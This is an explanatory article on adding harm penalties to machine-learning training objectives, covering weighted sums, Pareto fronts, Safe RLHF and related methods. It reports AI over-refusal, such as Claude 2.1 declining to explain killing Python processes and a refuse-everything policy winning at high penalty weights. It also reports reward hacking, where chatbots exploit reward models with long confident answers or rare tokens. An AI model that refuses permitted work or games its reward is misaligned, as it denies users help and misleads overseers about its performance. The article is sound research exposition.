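# Training Objectives That Penalise Harm to Users, and the Difficulty of Specifying the Penalty

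## What a harm penalty in a training objective is

A harm penalty is a term in a machine-learning objective, the quantity that training is meant to maximise. It lowers that quantity when a system's outputs hurt people, or when some measurement suggests that they do. For a chatbot, the objective might reward helpful answers and subtract something for dangerous advice. For a social media feed, it might reward clicks and comments and subtract something for posts that users later regret seeing. Developers add these penalties because training on the task alone gives a system no incentive to avoid harm that doesn't affect its score. The subtraction is simple, and most of the difficulty is in measuring the harm, especially harm to wellbeing (roughly, how well a person's life goes for them), which people define in conflicting ways and server logs don't record.

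### Training as the raising of a number

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers in small steps to improve a score. In supervised learning the score comes from labelled examples, such as a million photographs, each with the name of the object it shows. The model assigns a probability to every possible name, and a loss function computes a number that is larger the less probability the model gave the right name. A loss is an objective with the sign reversed, so training lowers it. For each batch of photographs, the training algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then makes those changes.

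Recommender systems, the programs that choose and order what people see on a platform, rely largely on predictions of this kind. *Beyond Engagement*, a summary by the nonprofit Partnership on AI of a workshop it held in September 2020, describes the usual arrangement. A model predicts which items a user will click, comment on or keep watching, and a scoring formula combines the predictions, with a weight for each type of behaviour. The labels are easy to collect, since the user either clicked or did not. But a click is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and clickbait can attract clicks without improving the quantity that matters.

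A chatbot rarely has one right answer to copy, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then ask people which of several answers to a prompt is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the chatbot generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. The chatbot being trained in this last step is called the policy, meaning the rule by which a system chooses its outputs.

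The reward model is a proxy too, and optimisation finds its weak spots. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone more, and strings of rare tokens (words or pieces of words) that happen to push the score up. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason why RLHF typically includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

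maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy, while β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from π₀. In practice, the program estimates the KL term for each token as its log probability under π minus its log probability under π₀. If a token has a probability of 5% under π₀ and 50% under π, its penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β.

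This literature often cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. It also often discusses specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while failing its purpose. Reinforcement learning papers mostly call this reward hacking.

### The general form and its four parts

With a harm penalty, the objective becomes:

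maximise the average of T(x, y) − λ · H(x, y)

T is the task score, which measures how well the system does its job; H is the measured harm; and λ is the weight, the amount subtracted from the task score for each unit of measured harm. An objective with a KL penalty has the same form, which Lambert writes as a reward minus λ times a regularising term. But the KL penalty increases with distance from an earlier model, whether or not the change hurts anyone. If the earlier model gave bad advice, continuing to give it incurs no penalty.

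Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a question. One has a task score of 8 and a harm score of 3, and the other has a task score of 6 and a harm score of 0.5. Each answer's total is its task score minus λ times its harm score. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 6.5 and 5.75, so training favours the more harmful answer. With λ at 1, they are 5 and 5.5, so training favours the less harmful one. The preference switches at λ = 0.8, so the same two answers can be ranked either way depending on the λ someone chooses.

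Someone has to specify the rule of combination, the weight, the harm signal and the baseline before the formula means anything. Subtraction is only one possible rule, and it allows a high enough task score to offset any amount of harm. A developer who finds that unacceptable can cap harm instead. The weight, λ, depends on units as well as values. If the harm score is rescaled from 0–1 to 0–100, λ has to be divided by a hundred to get the same behaviour, so an outsider learns very little from "λ = 0.5" without knowing the scale. Raising λ moves training towards policies with less measured harm, ideally along the Pareto front, where any further reduction in harm lowers the task score.

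The harm signal is whatever quantity is used for H in the formula. It might be the output of a cost model (a reward model that scores harmfulness, so lower is better) or a prediction of how users would answer a survey. The baseline is the situation against which harm is measured. Someone who sleeps badly after an hour with a chatbot may be worse off than if they had spent the hour reading a novel, but better off than if they had spent it alone with their worries. The size of H, and even its sign, depends on which baseline the designer chose.

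### The chatbot that reassures someone every night

A wrong answer is relatively easy to penalise. If a chatbot gives the wrong departure time for a train, someone can check the timetable and mark the answer as an error, and training then makes that answer less likely.

Suppose a woman pastes the day's messages into a chatbot each night and asks whether her friends are angry with her. The chatbot replies, accurately and kindly, that the messages look friendly. She feels better and gives the answer a thumbs-up. Six months later, she can hardly read a text message without asking the chatbot to interpret it.

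Clinicians have a standard account of how this could happen. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* describes a loop of negative reinforcement in which distress prompts a request for reassurance, the reassurance brings relief, and the relief makes the next request more likely. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, add that instant answers cut short the learning thought to make exposure therapy work, in which patients stay with their uncertainty long enough to discover that the thing they fear does not happen. Unlike relatives who supply the answers, a chatbot does not eventually tire or push back.

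At least one documented case is close to the imagined one. In *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, Armstrong (2026) describes a patient in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression who began using ChatGPT for customer emails in the summer of 2024, at her boss's suggestion. Over two years she came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, for reading a partner's intentions from screenshots, and for predicting whether graduate schools would admit her. She felt more confident in the short term but less confident in her own judgement in the long term. The report covers a single patient, who described her experience to a clinician without any standardised measure, and Armstrong says it cannot confirm causation. Zaboski and colleagues likewise note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI system weakens the learning that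 therapy depends on. The mechanism is therefore plausible but unproven, which is part of the difficulty of training on it.

This sort of harm differs from a wrong train time in four ways. First, it is a downstream effect, meaning that it appears after the system has produced its output, in this case months later. Standard RLHF doesn't account for such effects. In the set-up Lambert describes, each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no influence on the next prompt. But this harm arises because Monday's answer influences Tuesday's question. Developers can model a whole conversation as one longer episode, but this harm develops over half a year of separate conversations. According to *RLHS* (2025), existing schemes for training chatbots that advise people on decisions measure the user's satisfaction immediately and not whether the decision turned out well, which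 can reward a chatbot for inflating the user's expectations.

The harm is also spread over perhaps 180 answers, none of which was bad on its own. A function H(x, y) that scores one answer at a time will give the first night's answer and the last night's nearly the same score, because the texts are nearly the same. A penalty heavy enough to discourage the last answer would also discourage the first, which was probably the right thing to say. Zaboski and colleagues similarly say of treatment that an environment that never answers is not ideal either.

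Armstrong's patient had sought reassurance from people long before she had a chatbot, and she used it more when she was applying to graduate school or going through a breakup. Heavy use and distress would therefore occur together even if the chatbot did no harm.

Labels are also scarce. Armstrong knows of no widely accepted instrument for measuring this kind of reliance. Zaboski and colleagues argue that hours of use are not an adequate measure, because what matters is the function the chatbot serves for the person. They list drafting emails as an example of healthy use, but emails were a major part of the problem for Armstrong's patient. A classifier that sorted conversations by topic would therefore misjudge either the healthy user or the patient.

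### Penalties, filters and tests

A harm penalty changes a model's parameters during training, which changes how likely the model is to give particular answers later. Many chat products also use a filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's reply (Lambert mentions two, WildGuard and Llama Guard). The product blocks what the filter flags, but the model stays just as likely to produce the same output again. Content moderation on social media works like a filter. According to Partnership on AI, it determines what should not appear at all, but not which of the remaining thousands or millions of items each person should see.

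A test before release does not change the model. Evaluators prompt the model and count the bad answers, and the developer decides whether to ship it, delay it or train it further. If the developer then trains on the test score, the test becomes part of the objective, and Goodhart's law applies to it too. A filter or test that checks one reply at a time would do little for the woman with the messages, because every reply would pass.

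It can be hard to tell from outside which of these mechanisms produced a given behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" the Python processes on a server, which only means stopping some running programs. Users blamed such over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, on "too much RLHF". Lambert is more careful, attributing it to the balance between safety and usefulness set by the training data and the developer's guidelines, and also to deployment settings, such as the standing instructions placed before a conversation.

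### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long penalised unwanted behaviour, but penalties for damage outside the task owe much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper's running example is an office robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because an objective that covers one aspect of the world implicitly gives no value to the others. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but there are also electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything in advance. The paper therefore considers a general penalty on "change to the environment", which it calls an impact regulariser. The designer must then decide what baseline to measure change against.

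Amodei and colleagues noted that side effects are themselves a proxy for damage to other people's interests, which is what designers care about. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. They also anticipated the measurement problem. The ideal signal for the robot would be how happy a user is after inspecting the office in detail for hours, but the practical one is whether the user seems happy at first sight. They did not expect penalties to replace extensive testing or careful thought by designers about how each system might fail.

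Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, examines the side effects of commercial platforms on users, their communities and sometimes people who never use the product. He proposes four steps: identify the affected community and involve it, choose a wellbeing metric, use that metric as a target for managers or as part of the algorithm's objective (or both), then evaluate the outcome and adapt. The target for managers matters because a product team accountable for wellbeing could replace personalised ranking with a chronological feed, a change that no setting of λ in the ranking formula would produce.

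Stray's metrics enter the objective as quantities to increase. Arithmetically, this is the same as subtracting a harm penalty, unless the penalty counts losses below some baseline but gives no credit for gains above it.

He reconstructed two cases from public statements. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. The company asked a panel of thousands of users which interactions they found meaningful, trained a model to predict them, and added the prediction to the existing ranking objective. It told investors that changes to video recommendations, among others, had cut time on Facebook by roughly 5%, or about 50 million hours a day. YouTube had been pursuing watch time, and in 2015 it began using surveys of user satisfaction as well. In a separate decision it stopped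 recommending gruesome tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down half a per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above its old level.

Stray concludes that large companies will sometimes accept lower engagement for a social end, and that the long-run cost to the business may be small or nil. The cases support this, though the numbers come from the companies themselves. The cases provide very little evidence about wellbeing. Neither company published what happened to its users, and Stray found no record that either had consulted the people it meant to benefit. He thinks even a regular survey question about life satisfaction would not have shown Facebook's effect on wellbeing, because it would be hard to tell how much of any change was due to Facebook. The panel could report which interactions felt meaningful, but the effects of those interactions on people's lives occurred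 away from the platform, where Facebook had no data.

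## Weighted sums and the trade-off between task performance and harm

The objective T − λH is a weighted sum, the most common form of scalarisation, which means combining several scores into one number. Standard training algorithms need this because they can raise only one number at a time. In a weighted sum, λ alone sets how much harm a gain in performance is worth. But λ is an awkward control, because a routine step in training can change what it means, and there can be good compromises that no value of λ selects.

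### λ as an exchange rate

λ sets how much task score offsets one unit of harm, so a developer who deliberately rescales the harm score has to adjust λ to match. Normalisation is riskier because it can change this trade-off while λ stays the same.

Many training programs divide each score by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that no score dominates merely because its numbers are large. If σ_T and σ_H are the two standard deviations, the objective becomes T/σ_T − λ · H/σ_H. Multiplying everything by σ_T doesn't affect which policy is best, and it gives:

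T − λ · (σ_T / σ_H) · H

The effective weight on harm is therefore λσ_T/σ_H. Suppose λ is 1, and early in training the task scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the harm scores a standard deviation of 1, so the effective weight is 2. As the chatbot learns to avoid its worst answers, the harm scores bunch together and their standard deviation falls to 0.25. If the standard deviation of the task scores stays at 2, the effective weight rises to 8, although λ is still 1. The developer might have wanted a higher weight on the last few harmful answers, but the increase happened without anyone choosing it.

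The weight of harm relative to task performance also depends on whether the rewards are normalised before or after they are added. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes both orders among current methods. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, can add the rewards first and normalise the total, which keeps the relative weight at λ. GDPO and MO-GRPO normalise each reward separately and then add them, which lets the relative weight drift. Two teams that both report λ = 1 may therefore have trained with quite different relative weights.

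For a formula with wellbeing in it, Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose this reward for systems that recommend steps to people with depression or addiction:

R = w_eng · r_eng + w_emo · r_emo − w_safety · 1{safety violation}

Here r_eng is a reward for engagement, and r_emo measures how well the recommendation suits the user's emotional state. A separate model infers that state from signals such as the sentiment of the user's messages, their tone of voice or their self-reports. The last factor is 1 if the recommendation breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all three weights by ten would leave the preferred behaviour unchanged, so the designer is effectively choosing two ratios.

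Suppose r_eng and r_emo each run from 0 to 1, and the weights on r_eng, r_emo and the safety term are 1, 1 and 5. A violation that is sure to happen subtracts 5, and the other two terms can add at most 2, so within a single step it is never worth it. But a recommendation with a 10% chance of a violation has an average penalty of only 0.5, which an engagement gain of 0.6 outweighs. If an engineer redefines r_eng as minutes of use, a 20-minute session adds 20, four times the penalty for a sure violation, even though the weights haven't changed. The safety term also subtracts the same 5 for a tactless reminder as for a dangerous suggestion to someone in crisis, if the rules class both as violations.

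Instead of setting the weights by hand, Keerthana and Gupta suggest either computing the range of available trade-offs and choosing from it, or learning the weights in an outer training loop. The outer loop needs its own loss to rank the resulting policies, so someone must still decide how much a gain in safety is worth when choosing that loss. Their proposal is conceptual and they leave empirical tests to future work, so they offer no evidence about which weights would serve users well.

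### The policy that no weight selects

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. A developer who tries every λ can still miss some policies on the front, as an example with just three policies shows.

| Policy | Task score | Harm | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2/3 | Total at λ = 0.8 | Total at λ = 1 |
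|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 63.3 | 58 | 50 |
| B | 76 | 22 | 65 | 61.3 | 58.4 | 54 |
| C | 70 | 10 | 65 | 63.3 | 62 | 60 |

A does the task better than B but causes more harm, and C causes less harm than B but does the task worse. None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front, and plenty of developers would choose B if they saw the list. But B never has the highest total. Moving from A to B lowers the task score by 14 points and harm by 18, so B beats A only if λ is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Moving from B to C lowers the task score by 6 and harm by 12, so B beats C only if λ is below 0.5. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. A and C tie at λ = 2/3, where B is two points behind them.

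As a developer gradually raises λ from 0.5 to 0.66, harm and the task score don't change. At 0.67, harm drops from 40 to 10 and the task score from 90 to 70. If A is too harmful and C is too cautious, no value of λ gives a result between them, although a rule that capped harm at 25 would have selected B.

Plotting harm on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis shows why. Policies with equal totals lie on a straight line with slope λ, and maximising the total means moving that line up as far as it can go while still touching a policy. At B's level of harm, the line through A and C is at a task score of 78. B scores 76, which puts it below that line, so the last policy the moving line touches is always A or C. With a task score of 79, B would be above the line through A and C, and it would have the highest total for any λ between about 0.61 and 0.75.

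Fronts with dents are called non-convex. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ParetoHqD* that if the front curves inward along its whole length, only its two ends can have the highest total. They also object that very different outcomes can have the same total. At λ = 2/3, a program that selected training examples by their totals would treat an A-like answer and a C-like answer as interchangeable, and a model trained on the mixture would learn conflicting habits. Their alternative turns the user's weights into a direction in the space of scores, drawn from the best available value of each score towards a compromise point, and trains on the good examples nearest to that direction.

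The dent also appears in deep sea treasure, a standard test problem in which an agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) used a small version with three solutions on the front: a treasure worth 1 after 3 moves, one worth 26.25 after 5, and one worth 100 after 7. Equal weights on treasure and time lead to the largest treasure, and a weight of 0.01 on treasure against 0.99 on time leads to the smallest. No pair of positive weights leads to the middle one, because it would beat the smallest only if each move subtracted less than about 12.6 units of treasure from the total, and the largest only if each move subtracted more than about 36.9. Nguyen's agent found the middle treasure only after he capped the treasure score at a threshold, so the total was no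 longer a plain weighted sum.

It is less clear how much this matters for chatbots, and two recent papers reach different conclusions. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning on language models makes the relation between parameters and scores highly non-convex, so no fixed set of weights can find the best trade-offs. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) cite a theorem that supports the opposite conclusion under certain conditions. If a change of variables makes every objective strongly convex (bowl-shaped, for a quantity to be minimised), each weight gives exactly one solution, and sweeping the weights reaches the entire front. They show that this condition holds for a class of reinforcement learning problems with a KL penalty, including ones that resemble RLHF with competing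 rewards.

Both may be right, because the theorem is about the best policies that exist, not the ones training finds. In its basic form, it assumes that there is a finite set of situations and that the probability of each action in each situation can be set freely. A neural network's probabilities can't be set this way, and training may stop well short of the best policy. The front in question also plots rewards with the KL penalty already deducted, so it may differ in shape from the front of raw task and harm scores. A developer therefore has to train at several weights to find out whether the front has a dent.

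Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results, even on a front with no dents. Suppose the best task score available at harm level H is 20√H. Maximising 20√H − λH gives a harm level of 100/λ², which is 100 at λ = 1, 25 at λ = 2, about 11 at λ = 3 and about 6 at λ = 4. A team that trained models at these four weights would have three with fairly low harm, one with much higher harm, and none between 25 and 100.

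SURF is a procedure for choosing the weights so that this doesn't happen. It measures how far the result moves along the front as the weight changes, then picks the weights at which the result has moved a quarter of the total distance, half of it, and so on. These distances aren't known in advance, so SURF trains at a first set of weights, estimates the distances from the results, chooses better weights and repeats. Jiang and colleagues prove that for two objectives, under their regularity conditions, the error in the estimate shrinks steadily to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N sets the number of weights. In their experiments, which include language model alignment, they report more even coverage than rival methods for the same training budget. SURF still uses a weighted sum, so it can't reach a policy like B.

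### When doing nothing scores best

A fourth policy for the table, D, refuses every request. Its task score and measured harm are both 0, so its total is 0 at every λ. C's total is 70 − 10λ, which falls below 0 once λ exceeds 7. Above that point, D is the best policy available. This is the extreme case of over-refusal, and a training algorithm that selects D has correctly maximised the total. The result depends on counting a refusal as harmless, which is a choice about the baseline.

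An early deep learning example of this failure comes from the same 2018 study, in a task called mountain car. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley, so the car has to back up one slope to gain speed for the other. Nguyen gave the agent three separate penalties of one point each, for every time step, every backward acceleration and every forward acceleration. An attempt ended when the car got out or after 100 steps. He trained the agent with six sets of weights. With three of them, the agent learned to always choose the null action, which applies no throttle, so the car stayed in the valley and incurred no acceleration penalties.

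Those three sets all put a weight of zero on time, so the agent had no reason to leave the valley and sitting still was the right answer. Nguyen warns more broadly against setting the time weight "too low", and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose getting out takes 60 steps with the engine on throughout, and ignore discounting (the usual practice of counting later rewards for less). Escaping incurs 60 time penalties and 60 acceleration penalties, while sitting still incurs 100 time penalties. Sitting still therefore wins even at ordinary-looking settings, as long as the penalty for an acceleration is more than two thirds of the penalty for a time step.

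For a chatbot, the threshold depends on the prompt. Answering a question about medication doses might have an expected harm of 2 and a task value of 5, so refusing scores higher on that question once λ exceeds 2.5, well before it scores higher across all prompts. A developer who watches only the average scores would see a modest fall in helpfulness, even though people asking about doses would get no answer.

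### When gradients conflict

Training adjusts a policy in small steps rather than choosing from a list of finished ones, and the scores can conflict at any step. The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. With a weighted sum, each step follows the task gradient plus λ times the safety gradient, which gives the direction that lowers harm fastest.

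Suppose a model has two parameters, a task gradient of (4, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product, 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3, is negative, so a small step along either one makes the other score worse. If the safety gradient is weighted by λ = 1, the combined step is (3, 2). Its dot product with the safety gradient is −1, so this step improves the task score but increases harm, even though the objective penalises harm. At λ = 2 the step is (2, 3), which improves both scores.

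So conflicting gradients don't always force a trade-off between task performance and safety. They do on a smooth stretch of the front, where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Training with a weighted sum stops where the task gradient and λ times the safety gradient cancel. Before that point, some step improves both scores, but training may not take it.

ORPG, the method of Fang and colleagues, computes a separate gradient for each reward. If the gradients conflict and the two objectives have equal priority, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, this turns (4, 1) into (2.5, 2.5) and (−1, 1) into roughly (−0.3, 1.2), and the sum of the two improves both scores. If one objective has priority, ORPG changes only the other objective's gradient.

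ORPG also rebalances gradients that agree. If one gradient is ten times as long as the other, their plain sum points mostly in the direction of the longer one. ORPG reduces that ratio, for instance to the square root of ten, about 3.2. It then blends the rebalanced step with the plain sum, giving the rebalanced step more weight the more closely the gradients agree. The resulting step keeps the length of the plain sum.

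Fang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps on general instructions, using one model to score usefulness and another to score harmlessness. ORPG averaged 5.59 on usefulness and 6.90 on harmlessness across three test sets. The best rival scores were 5.17 and 6.46, from two different methods. When they switched off the rebalancing of agreeing gradients, ORPG's scores fell to 5.21 and 6.71. When they switched off only the handling of conflicts, the scores fell just slightly, to 5.56 and 6.86.

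The training logs fit this. The gradients for usefulness and harmlessness pointed in broadly the same direction for most of the run, and the versions without rebalancing recorded no conflicts. In this experiment, much of what might have looked like a trade-off was one reward dominating the other, which is close to the scaling problem that normalisation tries to solve. However, the models that scored the results had also supplied the training signal, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce whatever those models score highly.

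In a second experiment, on mathematics, correct answers had priority over short ones. ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.14 percentage points over the starting model, to 66.7%, and shortened responses by 19%. The rival methods produced much shorter answers, but their accuracy fell to around 60%.

Lu and colleagues adjust the weighting during training because some objectives are easy to learn and stop improving early. The simpler of their two methods keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the model has extended the Pareto front found so far. The factor applies equally to every objective, so it makes promising updates larger without changing the exchange rates between objectives. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised accuracy on maths problems from 83.2% to 85.0% and cut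 the average response from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%.

The other method does change the exchange rates. At each step it sums the gradients of all the objectives, measures how closely each objective's gradient aligns with that sum, and multiplies the objective's weight by a factor that grows with that alignment. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or if learning it also helps the others. With GRPO, this method matched the 83.6% accuracy of the best fixed weighting while using 650 tokens per response instead of 831. It also needed about six fewer training steps on average, out of roughly 70. The weight on brevity fell quickly from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

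The objectives in these tests were mostly accuracy, brevity and clarity, and the second method may be a poor fit for a harm penalty. It reduces the weight of an objective that conflicts with a stronger one, but a harm penalty is needed most when it conflicts with the task. In the two-parameter example, the sum of the gradients is (3, 2). The dot product with this sum is 14 for the task gradient and −1 for the safety gradient. With a modest step size (0.05), the rule would move the weights from half each to about 68% for the task and 32% for safety. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between weights stays bounded, so the penalty's weight could not fall to zero, but it could become small. They also report limited gains from their methods on two models for which shorter answers meant less accurate ones.

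### How often the objectives disagree

Before training anything, a developer can measure how often two qualities conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, used datasets with several responses to each prompt and ratings of each response on several qualities. The conflict rate for two qualities is the share of response pairs in which one quality favours the first response and the other favours the second. They computed this rate for helpfulness against seven other qualities, then trained models at a range of weights and checked when both scores improved on the starting model. Verbosity appears twice in their results because they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones.

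| Paired with helpfulness | Who rated the responses | Conflict rate | Weights at which both scores improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Verbosity (longer) | People | 22.6% | One |
| Verbosity (shorter) | People | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | None |
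| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | None |

For the human ratings, the conflict rate is a good guide to whether changing the weight trades one objective for another. Correctness and helpfulness hardly ever conflict, and a single model can improve both at any weight, so there is no point in offering users a choice between them. Brevity and helpfulness conflict in three out of four pairs, and changing the weight improves one while worsening the other.

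The guide fails for the GPT-4 ratings. The conflict rates are moderate, and the starting model's more helpful answers also tended to be more honest, yet every trained model got worse on the second quality. Tsoi and Dönmez found that these models had begun to ramble, with responses of up to about 970 words, nearly all containing repeated phrases. When they generated the responses again with a control on repetition, the length more than halved and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They don't treat this as conclusive, because the control also changed the content of the answers and the same reward model judged both versions. Still, a team looking only at the first scores would have concluded that honesty reduces helpfulness, when at least part of the decline came from how the models generated text.

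None of the seven pairs includes harm. Tsoi and Dönmez did train separate models on helpfulness and harmlessness, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and found a trade-off. As the weight on helpfulness rose, the average helpfulness score rose and harmlessness got worse. They trained each model only once, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

That seems to contradict the ORPG experiment, in which both scores rose together and the gradients mostly aligned. The difference may come from the prompts. Fang and colleagues trained on general instructions, where a clear and careful answer scores well on both measures. The PKU-SafeRLHF set-up includes adversarial prompts, and if someone asks for help with a crime, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one. The starting models also differed, so this is a guess, but it suggests that a trade-off between helpfulness and harm can depend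 more on the particular request than on the chatbot as a whole, whereas a single λ gives harm the same weight for every request.

Calculating a conflict rate also requires ratings of the same responses for both task performance and harm. No such dataset exists for slow harms such as growing dependence on nightly reassurance.

### What noisy scores do to the front

All of this treats the harm score as correct. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, asked what happens when it isn't. They studied systems that select items or people, such as videos to promote or loans to approve. Each candidate has a profit score p and a welfare score w, which may be negative, and the system selects the candidate if

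(1 − α) · p + α · w ≥ 0

This is the weighted sum again, with welfare in place of harm and α/(1 − α) in place of λ. An α of 0.8 makes one unit of welfare worth four units of profit. The front has no dents here because the system decides about each of a large number of candidates separately and may decide some cases at random. It curves outward, so the first gains in welfare require giving up little profit and later ones require giving up more and more.

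Rolf and colleagues' YouTube example shows how steep the trade-off can be. They used 39,817 videos, with view counts as the measure of profit. For welfare, they used a quality score, which was an existing model's estimate of how unlikely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximised engagement, they could raise average quality by 1.1% for a 0.1% loss of engagement. At α = 0.8, a further 0.3% gain in quality reduced engagement by 5.2%, nearly 200 times as much engagement lost per unit of quality. They calculated these results from stored data, without changing any user's feed. The check against human labels used the same 541 videos on which the quality model had been trained, and Rolf and colleagues call this check optimistic.

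They then considered errors in the scores. If the system has only predictions of p and w, the front it can reach lies on or inside the true one, so at any level of profit it delivers at most the welfare that exact scores would allow. They also showed that the loss in the weighted total is at most (1 − α) times the average size of the error in the profit score plus α times the average size of the error in the welfare score. Suppose the average error is 0.1 for engagement and 0.6 for wellbeing. The loss is then at most 0.35 at α = 0.5 and at most 0.55 at α = 0.9. If wellbeing is harder to measure than engagement, the guarantee gets weaker as the developer gives wellbeing more weight.

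In one of their simulations, raising the weight on welfare (α) beyond a certain point also reduced actual welfare. True profit and true welfare had a correlation of 0.5, and the welfare score was much noisier than the profit score (its errors had a standard deviation of 2, against 0.5). Welfare fell because the cleaner profit score carried information about welfare, which a high α discarded in favour of the noisy score. Their numbers imply that welfare peaks at an α of about one third, and that putting all the weight on welfare achieves only about 77% of that peak. This depends on the positive correlation. If whatever keeps people engaged tends to hurt them, the engagement score doesn't help in this way, and in the simulations a negative correlation made the reachable front shrink.

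The system also chose from a fixed pool, so it couldn't produce new candidates that exploited these errors, the way a chatbot in training can.

Rolf and colleagues got their worst result with data on abalones. They used meat and shell as the profit and age as the welfare score, on the grounds that harvesting older animals does less damage to the population. With 33 training examples, 1% of the full set, the predictions still gave a usable trade-off. With 16, the welfare predictions were so poor that putting any weight on them lowered actual welfare. Rolf and colleagues could see this because the dataset recorded the animals' actual ages. A developer who trains a chatbot on predicted wellbeing usually has no record of users' actual wellbeing to check against.

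## Limits, products and concave scores as alternatives to a fixed weight

A developer who can't say how much task score a unit of harm is worth may still be able to say how much harm is too much. The objective can then take the form of a constrained problem:

maximise the average of T(x, y), subject to the average of H(x, y) ≤ d

Here d is the most harm the developer will accept on average. Other approaches keep a single formula but multiply the scores together, or apply a concave function to each score before adding them. How much extra task performance it takes to offset a given increase in harm then depends on how good each score already is.

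### Letting training find the weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained problem to chatbots. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

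A reward model was then trained on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safe or unsafe marks. The cost model needs the marks as well because a comparison shows only which of two answers is more harmful, and a limit requires a fixed point on the scale. Training set that point at 0 by pushing the costs of unsafe answers above it and the costs of safe answers below it.

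Reinforcement learning then alternates between two updates. The policy update holds λ still and improves the chatbot on its reward minus λ times its cost, all divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, cost carries half of the total weight, and at λ = 4 it carries four fifths. The other update changes λ, which is now a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts by itself until the policy meets the limit:

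ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α · (old λ) · (average cost − threshold)

The program estimates the average cost with a moving average of recent scores, and α sets the step size. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the threshold was −3. If the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the threshold, the logarithm of λ rises from 0 to 0.08, so λ becomes 1.083. If the average is −5 at the next update, λ drops to 0.99. If the average stayed at −1 for ten updates, λ would reach about 4, because each step grows with λ.

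Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small model even by 2023 standards, and added new adversarial prompts before the second and third. The share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. The high starting rate left plenty of room for improvement.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is limited evidence against fixed weights, because they tested none between 1 and 2. If the multiplier in Safe RLHF settles at 1.4, training ends with the same objective as a run with λ fixed at 1.4. The more certain advantage of Safe RLHF is that it searches for a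 suitable weight within a single run.

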